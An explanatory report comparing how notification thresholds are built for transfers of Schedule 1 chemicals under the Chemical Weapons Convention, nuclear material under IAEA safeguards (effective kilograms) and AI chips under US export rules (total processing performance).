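# Quantity thresholds for notifying transfers of chemicals, nuclear material and AI chips

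## What a notification threshold is made of

In a transfer notification, the sender informs an authority that a controlled item will move, or has moved, from one party to another, but does not ask permission. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which bans chemical weapons, send notifications when they ship small amounts of warfare agents to each other for research or medicine. States with nuclear safeguards agreements notify the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Some rules require notification of every transfer. Others set a threshold, an amount above which notification is required, so that the authority's staff don't have to process messages about trivial shipments.

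The question of where to set a threshold now also arises for accelerators, the AI chips that companies use to train and run AI models. No treaty on transfers of AI chips is in force. US rules set thresholds for chips, but most of them trigger a licence requirement rather than a duty to notify.

### Notification, licence, ban and declaration

An exporter that needs a licence cannot ship until the authority grants it, whereas one that only has to notify can ship if the authority doesn't reply. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement, a 1970s text known as INFCIRC/153, goes further than most notification rules. A state must tell the Agency about larger exports of nuclear material before they leave, so that inspectors can identify the material, check its quantity and composition if possible, and seal it once it is ready for shipping. Nothing the Agency does in response may delay the transfer.

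Other notifications come with a waiting period. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, applies the CWC to American companies. Under BIS's *General Information and Overview of the Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations (CWCR)*, a company must give 45 days' notice before it exports or imports a Schedule 1 chemical, one on the treaty's most restricted list. BIS replies with the earliest date the shipment may occur. The company still needs any export licence that other regulations require. Similarly, *Circumstances requiring advance notification*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), covers nuclear shipments for which the exporter already holds a licence.

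A licence and a notification for the same shipment involve different bodies and carry different information. National governments issue licences, whereas notifications can go to the IAEA or to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the CWC. A licence may be issued months before the goods move, while a notification gives the quantity and date of a particular shipment.

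Besides notification, the CWC uses bans and yearly declarations. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the treaty's detailed rules as copied on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, prohibits a state from sending any quantity of a Schedule 1 chemical to a country outside the treaty, and a recipient from passing any on to a third state. For a permitted transfer, both the sending and the receiving state must notify the OPCW's Technical Secretariat at least 30 days ahead. Within 90 days of the end of the year, each state also declares the past year's transfers, with the chemical, quantity, recipient and purpose of each. The declarations arrive far too late for anyone to inspect the shipments, but the Secretariat can compare the sender's list with the recipient's, and both with the notices.

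Real rules mix these instruments. A BIS rule published in the Federal Register in April 2024 distinguished a licence exception for advanced chips that required exporters to notify BIS first from another exception that required no notice. Under the first, notification took the place of a licence. Because thresholds can trigger different duties, one has to check which duty begins when a transfer crosses each one.

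### The seven parts

A threshold is usually quoted as one number, such as one effective kilogram. (An effective kilogram is a unit that weights nuclear material by type and enrichment, so that different materials can share one limit.) The number is only one of seven choices that the drafters have to make. The export clause of INFCIRC/153 makes nearly all of them in a single sentence:

| Part | The choice | Exports under INFCIRC/153 |
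|---|---|---|
| Item counted | Which goods, and which movements or holdings of them | Safeguarded nuclear material leaving the state |
| Weighting | How unlike items convert into one unit | Effective kilograms |
| Amount | How much triggers the duty | More than one effective kilogram |
| Parties | Whose transfers count together | All shipments to the same receiving state |
| Period | The time over which they count together | Three months |
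| Lead time | How far ahead notice is due | After the contract, and normally two weeks before preparation for shipping |
| Exemptions | What escapes the duty, or part of it | Material that the Agency has exempted from safeguards |

The parties and the period together form the aggregation rule. Without such a rule, an exporter could make a split shipment by dividing one intended transfer into several that each stay below the amount.

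Drafters also choose whether a threshold limits a flow (the amount acquired over a period), a stock (the amount held at one time) or both. The CWC limits both for Schedule 1 chemicals: a state may hold no more than one tonne at any given time, and may acquire no more than one tonne in any year. Only the acquisition limit needs a period, because the total acquired depends on how long one counts. BIS used a stock in its chip rule of November 2026, which requires a licence to supply any data centre that provides more than 12 million units of computing power to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The count runs across digitally linked data centres, according to *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a summary by the law firm Katten. An exporter therefore has to know about the customer's other sites and tenants, which is harder than counting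 the chips in a shipment.

Small differences in the parties and period that a threshold covers change which shipments must be reported to an authority. INFCIRC/153 requires the state to add up everything it sends to one destination. The NRC also uses one effective kilogram, over 90 days, but each licensee adds up only the shipments it expects to make itself. Suppose two American companies each send 0.6 effective kilograms to the same country in the same month. On a literal reading, neither company has crossed the threshold, though the country has received 1.2. The NRC may well learn of both shipments some other way, but the notification clause alone does not require the companies to report them.

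The length of the period over which transfers are added up can determine whether notice is required. *The Nuclear Safeguards (EU Exit) Regulations 2019* require an operator in Britain to notify the Office for Nuclear Regulation, the national regulator, if a facility's transfers to one state could exceed one effective kilogram in any twelve consecutive months. If a facility sends 0.4 effective kilograms to the same customer abroad every two months, no three-month window contains more than 0.8, so the clause in INFCIRC/153 is never triggered. Under the British rule, the six shipments in twelve months total 2.4 effective kilograms, so the operator must give notice.

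How far in advance notice must be given depends on what its recipient plans to do with it. Two weeks' notice of an outgoing shipment of nuclear material gives the IAEA time to send an inspector with seals. For incoming material, inspectors can wait until it is unpacked, so INFCIRC/153 allows notice as late as the day the receiving state takes responsibility for it. BIS requires 45 days' notice for chemicals, while the Chemical Weapons Convention requires 30. The extra days give the US government time to forward the notice.

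An exemption can remove the whole duty or just one part of it. The NRC requires notice of certain domestic shipments of nuclear material but exempts samples below 0.01 effective kilogram. The CWC's exemption for saxitoxin, a shellfish poison that laboratories use in diagnostic work, changes only the lead time. A transfer of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes still needs a notification, but the two states may send it as late as the time of transfer, so BIS accepts three days' notice from companies for these shipments instead of 45.

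### Chemicals and nuclear material

OPCW's *Controlled Chemicals* says that Schedule 1 chemicals "have been or can be easily used as chemical weapons" and have few or no peaceful uses. Notice is due for a transfer of any quantity, so there is no need to weight one agent against another or add up shipments over a period. Of the seven parts, the rule needs only the list of chemicals, the lead time and the exemptions.

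Such a rule works where legitimate trade is tiny, but nuclear material moves in bulk. The danger of a given weight also varies enormously, mostly because of enrichment, so the IAEA counts in effective kilograms rather than kilograms. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that most readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises that share to 3–5% for most power reactors and to around 90% for weapons. INFCIRC/153 defines enrichment as the combined weight of uranium-235 and uranium-233 divided by the total weight of the uranium.

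### Accelerators and total processing performance

Accelerators need weighting for a similar reason. A shipment of a thousand chips could be a thousand obsolete ones or a thousand of the fastest on sale. The American answer is total processing performance (TPP), a measure of one chip's computing speed weighted by the precision of its arithmetic. It belongs to entry 3A090 of the US control list, which BIS rewrote in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The technical notes to the entry give the formula:

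TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds a third. These steps make up the great majority of the computation in AI models. The formula multiplies by 2 because manufacturers conventionally count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each input. If a chip has several processing units, their scores are added together, and if it works at several precisions, the highest score counts.

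Because datasheets already include the factor of two, TPP is in practice the published speed, in trillions of operations a second, times the bit length. Nvidia lists the common SXM version of the H100, an accelerator it introduced in 2022, at 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second. According to a footnote in the datasheet, that figure assumes sparsity, a technique by which the chip skips zeros in the data, and the speed without it is half as high. TPP uses the speed without sparsity, about 989 trillion operations a second, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, or roughly 15,800.

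The 8-bit and 32-bit calculations give nearly the same answer. At 8 bits the H100 runs at about 1,979 trillion operations a second without sparsity, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. At 32 bits it runs at about 494.5 trillion, and 494.5 × 32 = 15,824. The scores are close because each halving of precision from 32 to 8 bits doubles the chip's speed, which offsets the smaller bit length. At 64 bits, which scientific computing needs and AI mostly does not, the score falls to 67 × 64 = 4,288, but the formula uses only the highest score.

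An exporter who mistakenly used the H100's headline figure of 1,979 would get a TPP of about 31,700. In January 2026, BIS moved some chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case licence review, with a TPP below 21,000 as one condition (Federal Register, 2026). The H100's correct TPP is well below that limit, so the error could make the chip appear ineligible for case-by-case review.

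### H100-equivalents

Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips being counted together. US regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, already required applicants for chip licences to state this total before the November 2026 rule. The totals run into the millions and mean little to most readers, so people often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Converting by TPP means dividing by about 15,800, the TPP of one H100. A chip with a TPP of 21,000 counts as about 1.3 H100-equivalents, and the 12 million aggregate TPP in the November rule comes to about 760. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch, a news site, for a figure of about 750, the same result with rounder numbers.

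Other definitions of an H100-equivalent compare chips at one fixed precision or by their speed on a real workload, and the choice of definition can change which of two chips ranks higher. Nvidia sells a second version of the H100, the NVL, with a TPP of about 13,400, calculated from the company's specifications. The NVL counts as 0.84 of an H100 SXM by TPP but 1.16 by memory bandwidth, since its memory delivers 3.9 terabytes a second against the SXM's 3.35. Memory bandwidth often limits how fast a chip can run a finished model, while training depends more on arithmetic speed. BIS evidently did not think TPP sufficient by itself, since the January 2026 conditions also limit memory bandwidth to 6,500 gigabytes a second. A threshold written in H100-equivalents therefore has to name the version of the chip and the conversion method, or two honest exporters will report different totals for the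 same shipment.

### What licence thresholds can teach

None of these American numbers was written for a notification system. The 12 million TPP figure triggers a licence requirement. The 21,000 figure affects only how BIS reviews the application, since the exporter needs a licence anyway.

Licence thresholds are still evidence, because whoever drafts one has to make most of the same choices as whoever drafts a notification threshold. BIS had to choose a unit for comparing different chips, set an amount and decide whether two linked data centres count as one. Companies with money at stake then responded to those choices, and their responses show where a definition is loose. INFCIRC/153 provides no such experience with chips, and there is no treaty on AI chips to learn from.

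The amounts used in licensing carry over less well to notification. A licence application can fail, so it is a greater burden on the exporter than a notification, and a regulator has reason to set the threshold higher. The prospect of refusal also discourages companies from applying. In its January 2026 rule, BIS expected about 100 more applications a year because companies are more likely to apply when they face a case-by-case review than a presumption of denial. Before the change, BIS was probably not hearing about some sales that companies wanted to make. A notification can't be refused, so an honest exporter has much less reason to stay below the threshold, though a buyer who wants to keep a purchase secret has almost as much reason as under licensing. Experience with licences therefore probably overstates how far lawful companies would go to avoid a notification threshold, and is a better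 guide to the behaviour of smugglers.

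## Notice for any quantity: Schedule 1 chemicals

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers nerve agents such as sarin and VX, the mustard gases, the natural toxins ricin and saxitoxin, and a few precursors that are one production step away from a nerve agent. The treaty requires notice of any transfer of these chemicals, whatever the quantity.

### The transfer rule

Part VI of the treaty's Verification Annex, in OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, allows a member state to hold and use Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes (defence against toxic chemicals), and only in the types and quantities that those purposes justify. The one-tonne limits on a state's holdings and on its yearly acquisitions also apply. One tonne is little by military standards, since OPCW (2025), in its report on 2024, put the main category of declared chemical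 weapons destroyed under the treaty at about 70,500 tonnes.

Members may transfer the chemicals only to other members and only for the same four purposes. Both states must notify the Technical Secretariat, the OPCW's permanent staff, at least 30 days before a transfer. The clause doesn't let the Secretariat refuse or delay it. Because both states report the same shipment, the Secretariat can see if one notice is missing and ask about it before the goods move.

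The ban on passing a chemical on to a third state makes these notices more informative. If onward transfers were legal, a notice would record only the first stop, and the Secretariat would need a further notice for each later leg to know where the chemical ended up. With the ban in place, the country named in the notice is the last one unless somebody breaks the rule. (On the wording, the recipient could still return the chemical to the sender, which is not a third state.)

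The treaty is less strict about production at home. Laboratories may make up to 100 grams of Schedule 1 chemicals a year for research, medical or pharmaceutical purposes without any declaration or inspection. With government approval, a facility may make up to 10 kilograms a year, and each state may also run one "single small-scale facility" that makes more. So a laboratory that makes 90 grams a year may never appear in a production declaration, but if it sends one milligram abroad, two governments must notify the OPCW. The Convention does not explain the difference, but a likely reason is that a chemical that stays in the country remains under one government's supervision and counts towards that state's one-tonne limit, while an export changes both.

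### Leaving time to pass the notice on

BIS requires 45 days' notice from American companies, which gives the government time to meet the treaty's 30-day deadline. Under BIS's *Advance notification and annual report of all exports of Schedule 1 chemicals*, a company that wants to ship on 1 June must notify BIS by 17 April. The United States must notify the OPCW by 2 May, so officials have 15 days to check the notice and send it on.

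In the notice, the company gives the chemical's name, structural formula and registry number, the quantity in grams, the planned date, the purpose, the names and addresses of both parties, and the export licence number if it has one. The company may send the notice before or after it applies for an export licence, so the 45 days can run while the application is pending, but it must submit the two separately.

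Under BIS's *Activities Involving Schedule 1 Chemicals*, trading companies and small laboratories must give notice, as must the facilities that already declare their production. An import without notice is illegal even if the shipment meets every other requirement. *Restrictions on activities involving Schedule 1 chemicals*, in the eCFR (the online edition of the federal regulations), lists notice alongside the requirements that the chemical come from a member state and serve a permitted purpose.

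BIS leaves itself a similar margin for the yearly declarations. Companies must report their past year's exports by 13 February, and the treaty's deadline is the end of March.

### The case for notifying any quantity

An argument for notifying every transfer, however small, needs four premises: small amounts can do harm, lawful transfers are few, the item is easy to identify, and one more notice adds little burden. The treaty does not make the argument in this form, but its text and the OPCW's figures provide evidence on all four.

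The treaty's criteria for listing a chemical in Schedule 1 are whether anyone has developed or used it as a weapon, how toxic it is, whether it is the last precursor before a listed agent, and whether it has any real peaceful use. Quantity is not a criterion. There is some evidence that groups without a state's resources can hurt people with such chemicals. OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that units of the Islamic State fired sulfur mustard into the Syrian town of Marea in 2015, after which a field hospital treated 55 casualties. That attack involved artillery, and it does not show how small a quantity of mustard is enough to injure people.

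The main value of requiring notice for any quantity is that a violation can be established without showing how much was transferred. When an inspector finds a parcel of sarin that neither government notified, nobody has to weigh it or trace earlier parcels. There are two fair objections to the rule. The drafters themselves tolerated small amounts, since they let laboratories make up to 100 grams a year undeclared, and people who plan an attack do not send notifications. These objections suggest that the rule does little to stop harm directly.

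There is better evidence that lawful transfers are few. The OPCW counted 29 transfers of Schedule 1 chemicals in 2023, which 17 states declared. Both the sending and receiving states had notified 28 of them, and only the receiving state had notified the other. That makes 57 notifications across the treaty's 193 members, or about one a week, which one official could easily read.

However, the treaty itself helps keep the number low by restricting the purposes for which states may have these chemicals, capping what each facility can make and banning onward transfers. National rules can narrow the trade further. BIS (2006) noted that only two US facilities, both belonging to the Department of Defense, could make Schedule 1 chemicals for protective purposes, and its regulations prohibit private companies from doing so. Notification didn't make the trade small, so the low count is no evidence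 that an any-quantity rule would be manageable for goods that companies already trade in bulk, such as AI chips. The 29 transfers also include only those that governments reported.

Schedule 1 chemicals can be hard to identify because several of the schedule's 16 numbered entries describe whole families of compounds. In these entries, any of several chemical groups may occupy a given position, and the treaty counts every possible combination as listed. An exporter therefore has to compare its chemical's structure with the entry, because the chemical's name or registry number may not appear there. The OPCW keeps a handbook to help. Its 2024 edition contains 2,236 chemicals from all three schedules that states had declared since 1997, according to *Handbook on Chemicals*, a page from India's national authority for the treaty (NACWC).

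States can also extend Schedule 1. They did so for the first time in 2019, adding three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). The additions, which include the nerve agents known as Novichoks, took effect on 7 June 2020, and sending these compounds abroad has required notice under the Schedule 1 rule since then.

A literal reading of "any quantity" would also cover traces. Saxitoxin occurs naturally in shellfish, so two governments would have to give notice of a shipment of contaminated shellfish. National authorities have therefore had to set thresholds. Under BIS rules, a mixture with less than 0.5% of Schedule 1 chemicals counts as containing none, if they are present only as unavoidable by-products or impurities. This condition stops companies from avoiding the rule by diluting a chemical on purpose. A 20-tonne shipment with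 a 0.4% impurity would need no Schedule 1 notice, even though it would contain 80 kilograms of a Schedule 1 chemical, while a vial containing one milligram of the same chemical needs 45 days' notice.

Britain faced the same problem with its licences, which are separate from transfer notices. Under the UK National Authority's *Schedule 1 licensing regime exemptions* (2019), samples of clothing or soil may be exempt from licensing if they show no visible contamination and are being sent for legitimate medical, analytical or research work, or for destruction. In practice, "any quantity" therefore means any quantity that someone deliberately made, bought or sent.

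Fifty-seven short messages a year add almost no paperwork for governments, and an exporter who already needs a licence has most of the information to hand. The delay from each notice is a bigger burden, and it became a problem with saxitoxin.

### Saxitoxin and the cost of waiting

The OPCW Scientific Advisory Board's *Saxitoxin Fact Sheet* (2014) describes a Schedule 1 toxin that the treaty banning biological and toxin weapons also covers. Saxitoxin occurs naturally and causes paralytic shellfish poisoning in people who eat contaminated shellfish, but it also has a use in diagnostic medicine. The Schedule 1 criterion of little or no peaceful use therefore fits saxitoxin less well than it fits sarin.

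A research group that plans its experiments months ahead can manage with 30 days' notice, but a clinic or food-safety laboratory may need a test sample within a week. The notice period originally applied to such samples just as it did to shipments of nerve agent. Two and a half years after the Convention came into force, its members added paragraph 5bis to the transfer rule, which removed the wait for medical and diagnostic transfers of 5 milligrams or less. The paragraph gives no reason for the change, but its narrow terms suggest it was meant for urgent testing. The 30-day period still applies to larger amounts, and to any amount sent for research that is neither medical nor diagnostic.

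States made the change under Article XV of the Convention, which sets a shorter procedure for technical changes to the annexes than for amendments to the main articles. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a technical change, it is approved unless a member objects within 90 days. If one objects, the conference of all members decides. Amending the main articles requires a special conference and then ratification by the states that voted for the amendment. The saxitoxin paragraph took effect on 31 October 1999, although states had to correct its text the following March. States also made the 2020 additions to Schedule 1 under Article XV.

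States then had to amend their national laws. OPCW (2000) reported that Finland was the first to notify it of amended legislation, timed to take effect on the day the treaty changed. In the United States, BIS issued its first regulations under the Convention in December 1999, with a 45-day notice period for exports and imports. BIS did not add the saxitoxin exception until April 2006, so on paper American importers had no shorter period for more than six years after the treaty allowed one.

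The three days' notice that BIS still requires is probably bearable for a diagnostic laboratory, though it would be a nuisance in an emergency.

The saxitoxin case therefore supports the premise about the burden of notification only if that burden includes sending the notice but not the waiting period. States still require notice for even the smallest medical sample but dropped the waiting period, which suggests that its length caused the trouble. They also kept the ban on onward transfers, so a distributor who receives saxitoxin from one country still cannot resell it to a clinic in another.

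Paragraph 5bis has no aggregation rule, so a sender with 20 milligrams could divide it into four parcels and avoid the 30-day wait for each. This matters much less than it would if small parcels were exempt from notice, because both governments must still notify the Secretariat of every parcel. The sender would gain speed, and the Secretariat would receive notices of four transfers instead of one.

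### Amounts for Schedules 2 and 3

The same treaty uses amounts for its other two lists. Schedule 2 contains toxic chemicals and precursors that pose a significant risk but have some industrial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in very large quantities. Phosgene, for instance, was a poison gas in the First World War and is now an ingredient of plastics. The treaty's main thresholds for these chemicals apply to factories, as follows:

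| Chemicals | Site must declare above | Site open to routine inspection above | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| BZ, an incapacitating agent on Schedule 2 | 1 kg | 10 kg | Amount made, processed or consumed in any of the last three years, or planned for the next |
| Other toxic chemicals on Schedule 2 | 100 kg | 1 tonne | As for BZ |
| Precursors on Schedule 2 | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes | As for BZ |
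| All Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes in total | Amount made in the last year or planned for the next |

These amounts require a site to make a yearly declaration and, at the higher amount, make it liable to inspection, but none of them triggers a transfer notification. Because the amount for inspection is higher, OPCW could inspect only 229 of the 457 declarable Schedule 2 sites at the end of 2024, whereas all 28 declared Schedule 1 facilities were open to inspection.

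The treaty requires no advance notice for transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members. Each state reports its yearly imports and exports of each chemical, broken down by country. The treaty has banned members from trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members since 29 April 2000. Members may export a Schedule 3 chemical to a non-member if that state's government certifies that recipients will use it only for permitted purposes and will not pass it on. The certificate must also state the types and quantities, the end uses, and the names and addresses of the end users. This is much the same information as in a Schedule 1 notice, but it goes to the exporting government instead of the OPCW. Seven states declared Schedule 3 exports to non-members in 2023, involving four chemicals and three receiving countries.

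The guidelines in OPCW's text of the treaty explain most of the choice. They describe Schedule 1 chemicals as having little or no permitted use, Schedule 2 chemicals as not being made in large commercial quantities, and Schedule 3 chemicals as ones that may be. The declaration thresholds rise accordingly, from 1 kilogram to 30 tonnes. In 2023, declared transfers of Schedule 3 chemicals totalled about 569,000 tonnes and involved 124 states. In 25-tonne road tankers, that would be almost 23,000 shipments, and more than 45,000 notices if both governments reported each one, compared with 57 notices for Schedule 1 that year. The Secretariat would struggle to find a suspicious shipment among so many notices about chemicals for plastics and detergents.

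Volume is a weaker explanation for the lack of advance notice for Schedule 2 chemicals. The 2023 total was about 9,300 tonnes, or fewer than 400 tankers on the same assumption, though real consignments are probably smaller and more numerous. An office that could handle 57 notices could perhaps have handled a few thousand. But advance notice would have delayed each sale and provided only a little more information, because the buyers are mostly ordinary manufacturers and, after 2000, the ban on trade with non-members had already closed off the most worrying destinations.

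Under the Convention, sites also generally need not declare a mixture with a low concentration of a Schedule 2 or 3 chemical unless its total weight, and the ease of recovering the chemical from it, pose a risk. The Convention left the exact percentages to later guidelines. In 2006, BIS exempted consumer goods in retail packaging from its own ban on Schedule 2 trade with non-members, along with mixtures containing up to 1% of a Schedule 2 toxic chemical or up to 10% of a precursor. The earlier American rule had allowed 10% for both types of chemical.

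A concentration limit can exempt goods that a quantity limit would cover. The American ban doesn't apply to a tonne of cleaning fluid with 8% of a Schedule 2 precursor, which contains 80 kilograms of it, but does apply to 1 kilogram of the pure precursor. The concentration limit makes much more sense if the precursor is difficult and expensive to extract, which is presumably why the treaty's own test includes ease of recovery as well as weight.

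## Weighted quantity: the effective kilogram

Nuclear safeguards count every kilogram of uranium but give more weight to more highly enriched material. One effective kilogram can be 1 kilogram of plutonium or 10 tonnes of natural uranium. Under a concentration limit, by contrast, a small increase in concentration can take a mixture from not counting at all to counting in full.

### The formula

Paragraph 104 of INFCIRC/153, as it appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Safeguards Agreements with the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026), sets a conversion factor for each type of material:

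| Material | Effective kilograms per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 |
| Uranium enriched to 1% or more | The enrichment squared |
| Uranium between 0.5% and 1%, which includes natural uranium | 0.0001 |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 0.00005 |
| Thorium | 0.00005 |

Depleted uranium is what remains after enrichment has removed some of the uranium-235. Thorium is a metal that a reactor can turn into uranium-233, which can also be used in bombs.

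The formula uses enrichment as a fraction, so uranium at 4% has a factor of 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016. DOE's *Effective Kilogram*, a definition from the US Department of Energy, gives the example of 10 kilograms of uranium at 3%, which comes to 0.009 effective kilograms. An exporter would need more than 1.1 tonnes of that uranium to exceed one effective kilogram. Because every material converts to the same unit, different materials can be added together. A shipment of 0.3 kilograms of plutonium and 500 kilograms of uranium at 4% comes to 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1 effective kilograms.

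The formula is older than INFCIRC/153. The 1968 edition of the IAEA's previous safeguards rules had the same factors but used them mainly to limit how often inspections took place. A reactor with no more than one effective kilogram got no routine inspections, one with up to five got at most one a year, and above 60 the inspectors had a right of access at all times. For material leaving the country, the 1968 rules called only for "sufficient advance notice" of "substantial amounts", without giving a number.

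INFCIRC/153, dated 1972, made one effective kilogram the threshold for notifying transfers but gives no reason for the amount. Since the notice lets inspectors examine a shipment, the drafters may have reused the amount below which the Agency had not considered a reactor worth inspecting routinely.

### What squaring the enrichment does

Multiplying the weight of uranium by its enrichment gives the weight of uranium-235 in it, and multiplying by the enrichment again discounts that weight according to how dilute it is. A 100-kilogram batch at 4% contains 4 kilograms of uranium-235 and counts as 0.16 effective kilograms. A batch of the same weight at 90% contains 90 kilograms and counts as 81, so 22.5 times as much uranium-235 has about 500 times the effective weight.

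INFCIRC/153 does not explain the squaring either, but the IAEA's safeguards glossary suggests a rationale in its estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. The estimate is 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three weeks for their pure compounds, and three to twelve months for uranium below 20%, which the state must enrich further. These times assume that the state has already built and tested every plant it needs. A state without an enrichment plant would take much longer, so the estimates probably understate how much safer dilute uranium is.

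Paragraph 37 of the same document uses a different scale for exempting small holdings from safeguards. A state can ask the Agency to exempt up to one kilogram in total of plutonium and enriched uranium. Uranium at 20% or above counts by weight times enrichment, and uranium below 20% counts by weight times five times the enrichment squared. Both formulas give a factor of 0.2 at exactly 20%. At 4%, the factor is 0.008, compared with 0.0016 from squaring alone. A state can therefore hold at most 125 kilograms of 4% uranium under exemption, but it can send up to 625 kilograms abroad without advance notice. The difference makes sense, because the Agency largely stops monitoring exempt material, whereas a shipment too small for advance notice is still under safeguards.

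Below 1% enrichment, the formula uses fixed factors instead of squaring the enrichment. Squaring natural uranium's 0.71% would give about 0.00005, so one effective kilogram would be nearly 20 tonnes. The fixed factor of 0.0001 halves that to 10 tonnes. The difference is larger for depleted uranium. At 0.2% enrichment, one effective kilogram would be 250 tonnes with squaring, but it is 20 tonnes with the fixed factor. Thorium contains no uranium-235, so squaring would count it as zero. The fixed factors are probably used because reactors can turn uranium-238 into plutonium and thorium into uranium-233. A formula based only on uranium-235 would not account for that route to a bomb.

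Because enrichment is squared, dilution also lowers the effective weight. If a plant blends 10 kilograms of uranium at 90% with natural uranium to reach 4%, it gets about 270 kilograms. The effective weight falls from 8.1 to about 0.43 kilograms, although all the uranium-235 is still there. The 1968 rules guarded against this when a plant blended safeguarded uranium with uranium outside safeguards. Unless the whole blend stayed under safeguards anyway, the part that did had to match the original material in both effective kilograms and the number of fissionable atoms. If the entire blend fell short in effective kilograms, all of it stayed under safeguards.

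The formula does not account for how hard the material is to extract. Half a tonne of fresh reactor fuel at 4% counts as 0.8 effective kilograms, so a state can export it without advance notice. After a few years in a reactor, the same fuel typically contains around 1% plutonium, or 5 kilograms. This counts as 5 effective kilograms, so sending the spent fuel back requires notice. But that plutonium is inside intensely radioactive fuel, and the Agency estimates that converting it takes one to three months, compared with weeks for a pure plutonium compound.

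Aggregate TPP, the sum used for AI chips, does not include anything like the second multiplication. Ten chips with a TPP of 2,000 add up to the same total as one chip with a TPP of 20,000. The nuclear equivalent would be to count uranium-235 by weight regardless of enrichment, so that a tonne of reactor fuel at 4% would count about the same as 44 kilograms of bomb-grade uranium. Whether slower chips should be discounted in a similar way depends on how hard it is to make many slow chips do the work of a few fast ones, which is a different technical question from how hard it is to enrich uranium.

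### One effective kilogram beside the significant quantity

The IAEA also uses the significant quantity, the approximate amount of a material from which the possibility of making one nuclear explosive device cannot be excluded. It allows for losses during conversion and manufacture, so it is larger than the amount in the finished weapon, and the IAEA warns in its glossary against confusing it with a critical mass. Inspections are planned to detect the diversion of one significant quantity or more.

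A significant quantity is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235 for uranium enriched to 20% or above, and 75 kilograms for uranium below 20%. The table converts both to total weight of uranium so that they can be compared with the notification limit.

| Material | One effective kilogram | One significant quantity | Limit as a share of a significant quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium | 1 kg | 8 kg | 12.5% |
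| Uranium at 90% | 1.2 kg | 28 kg | 4.4% |
| Uranium at 20% | 25 kg | 125 kg | 20% |
| Uranium at 4% | 625 kg | 1,875 kg | 33% |
| Natural uranium | 10 tonnes | 10 tonnes | 100% |
| Depleted uranium at 0.5% or below | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |
| Thorium | 20 tonnes | 20 tonnes | 100% |

Relative to the amount needed for a bomb, the limit is more than 20 times as strict for uranium at 90% as for natural uranium, and eight times as strict for plutonium. It makes sense for the limit to be stricter for these materials. If the limit for plutonium were 8 kilograms, the Agency would receive advance notice only of transfers large enough for a weapon. With natural uranium, the Agency can wait for a full significant quantity because the buyer would still need months of work to make a weapon.

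The significant quantity drops abruptly at 20% enrichment, from 75 kilograms of uranium-235 to 25, while the number of effective kilograms in a given mass of uranium rises smoothly with enrichment. One effective kilogram is therefore only about 7% of a significant quantity at 19.75% enrichment, but 20% of one at 20% enrichment. The notification limit looks stricter for the less dangerous material only because of the drop in the significant quantity.

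Uranium enriched to exactly 1% has the opposite problem. One effective kilogram of it is 10 tonnes, which contain 100 kilograms of uranium-235, a third more than a significant quantity. A state could therefore send 8 tonnes abroad, containing 80 kilograms of uranium-235, without advance notice. Up to an enrichment of about 1.3%, a state can send more than a significant quantity this way. The gap is small, and the uranium in it would need a great deal of further enrichment.

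A third mismatch involves uranium-233, which the formula treats exactly like uranium-235, so a kilogram of either in nearly pure form is about one effective kilogram. But the Agency's significant quantity for uranium-233 is 8 kilograms, the same as for plutonium and about a third of the figure for uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The formula has not changed since the 1960s, and none of these mismatches matters much for a notice that only has to bring a shipment to the Agency's attention.

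### Notice of exports and imports

Paragraphs 91 to 97 of INFCIRC/153 govern international transfers. Paragraph 91 determines which state is responsible for the material at each moment. The exporting and importing states agree on a handover point, no later than the material's arrival at its destination. A state does not become responsible for the material, or have to notify the Agency, merely because the shipment crosses its territory or travels on its ship or aircraft.

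The export notice required by paragraph 92 identifies the material and, if possible, its expected quantity and composition. It also gives the receiving state, the place and date of preparation, the approximate dates of dispatch and arrival, and the point of handover.

The place and date matter most because paragraph 76 gives inspectors who want to check an outgoing shipment access to any location named in the notice. Paragraph 83 lets them arrive with as little as 24 hours' warning. Inspectors have no such right to examine a shipment below the limit of one effective kilogram just before it leaves, although they may still see the material on a routine inspection.

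Paragraph 92 also contains the three-month clause on successive shipments to the same country. Suppose a fuel plant plans to send one customer 400 kilograms of uranium at 4% in January and another 400 kilograms in February. Each shipment is 0.64 effective kilograms and would not require notice by itself, but together they total 1.28 and do. If the February shipment goes to a customer in another country, neither requires notice. A shipper can still avoid notice by spacing out its deliveries, but the clause covers the ordinary case of a single order that arrives in parts.

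The wording treats such a series as one transfer made "by successive shipments", so a state could apparently cover the whole series in one notice. This works best when the exporter knows the schedule from the start. If an unexpected second order arrives after the first shipment has left, the state can no longer give advance notice of the first. INFCIRC/153 does not address this situation, though it lets the Agency and the state agree on different notice procedures.

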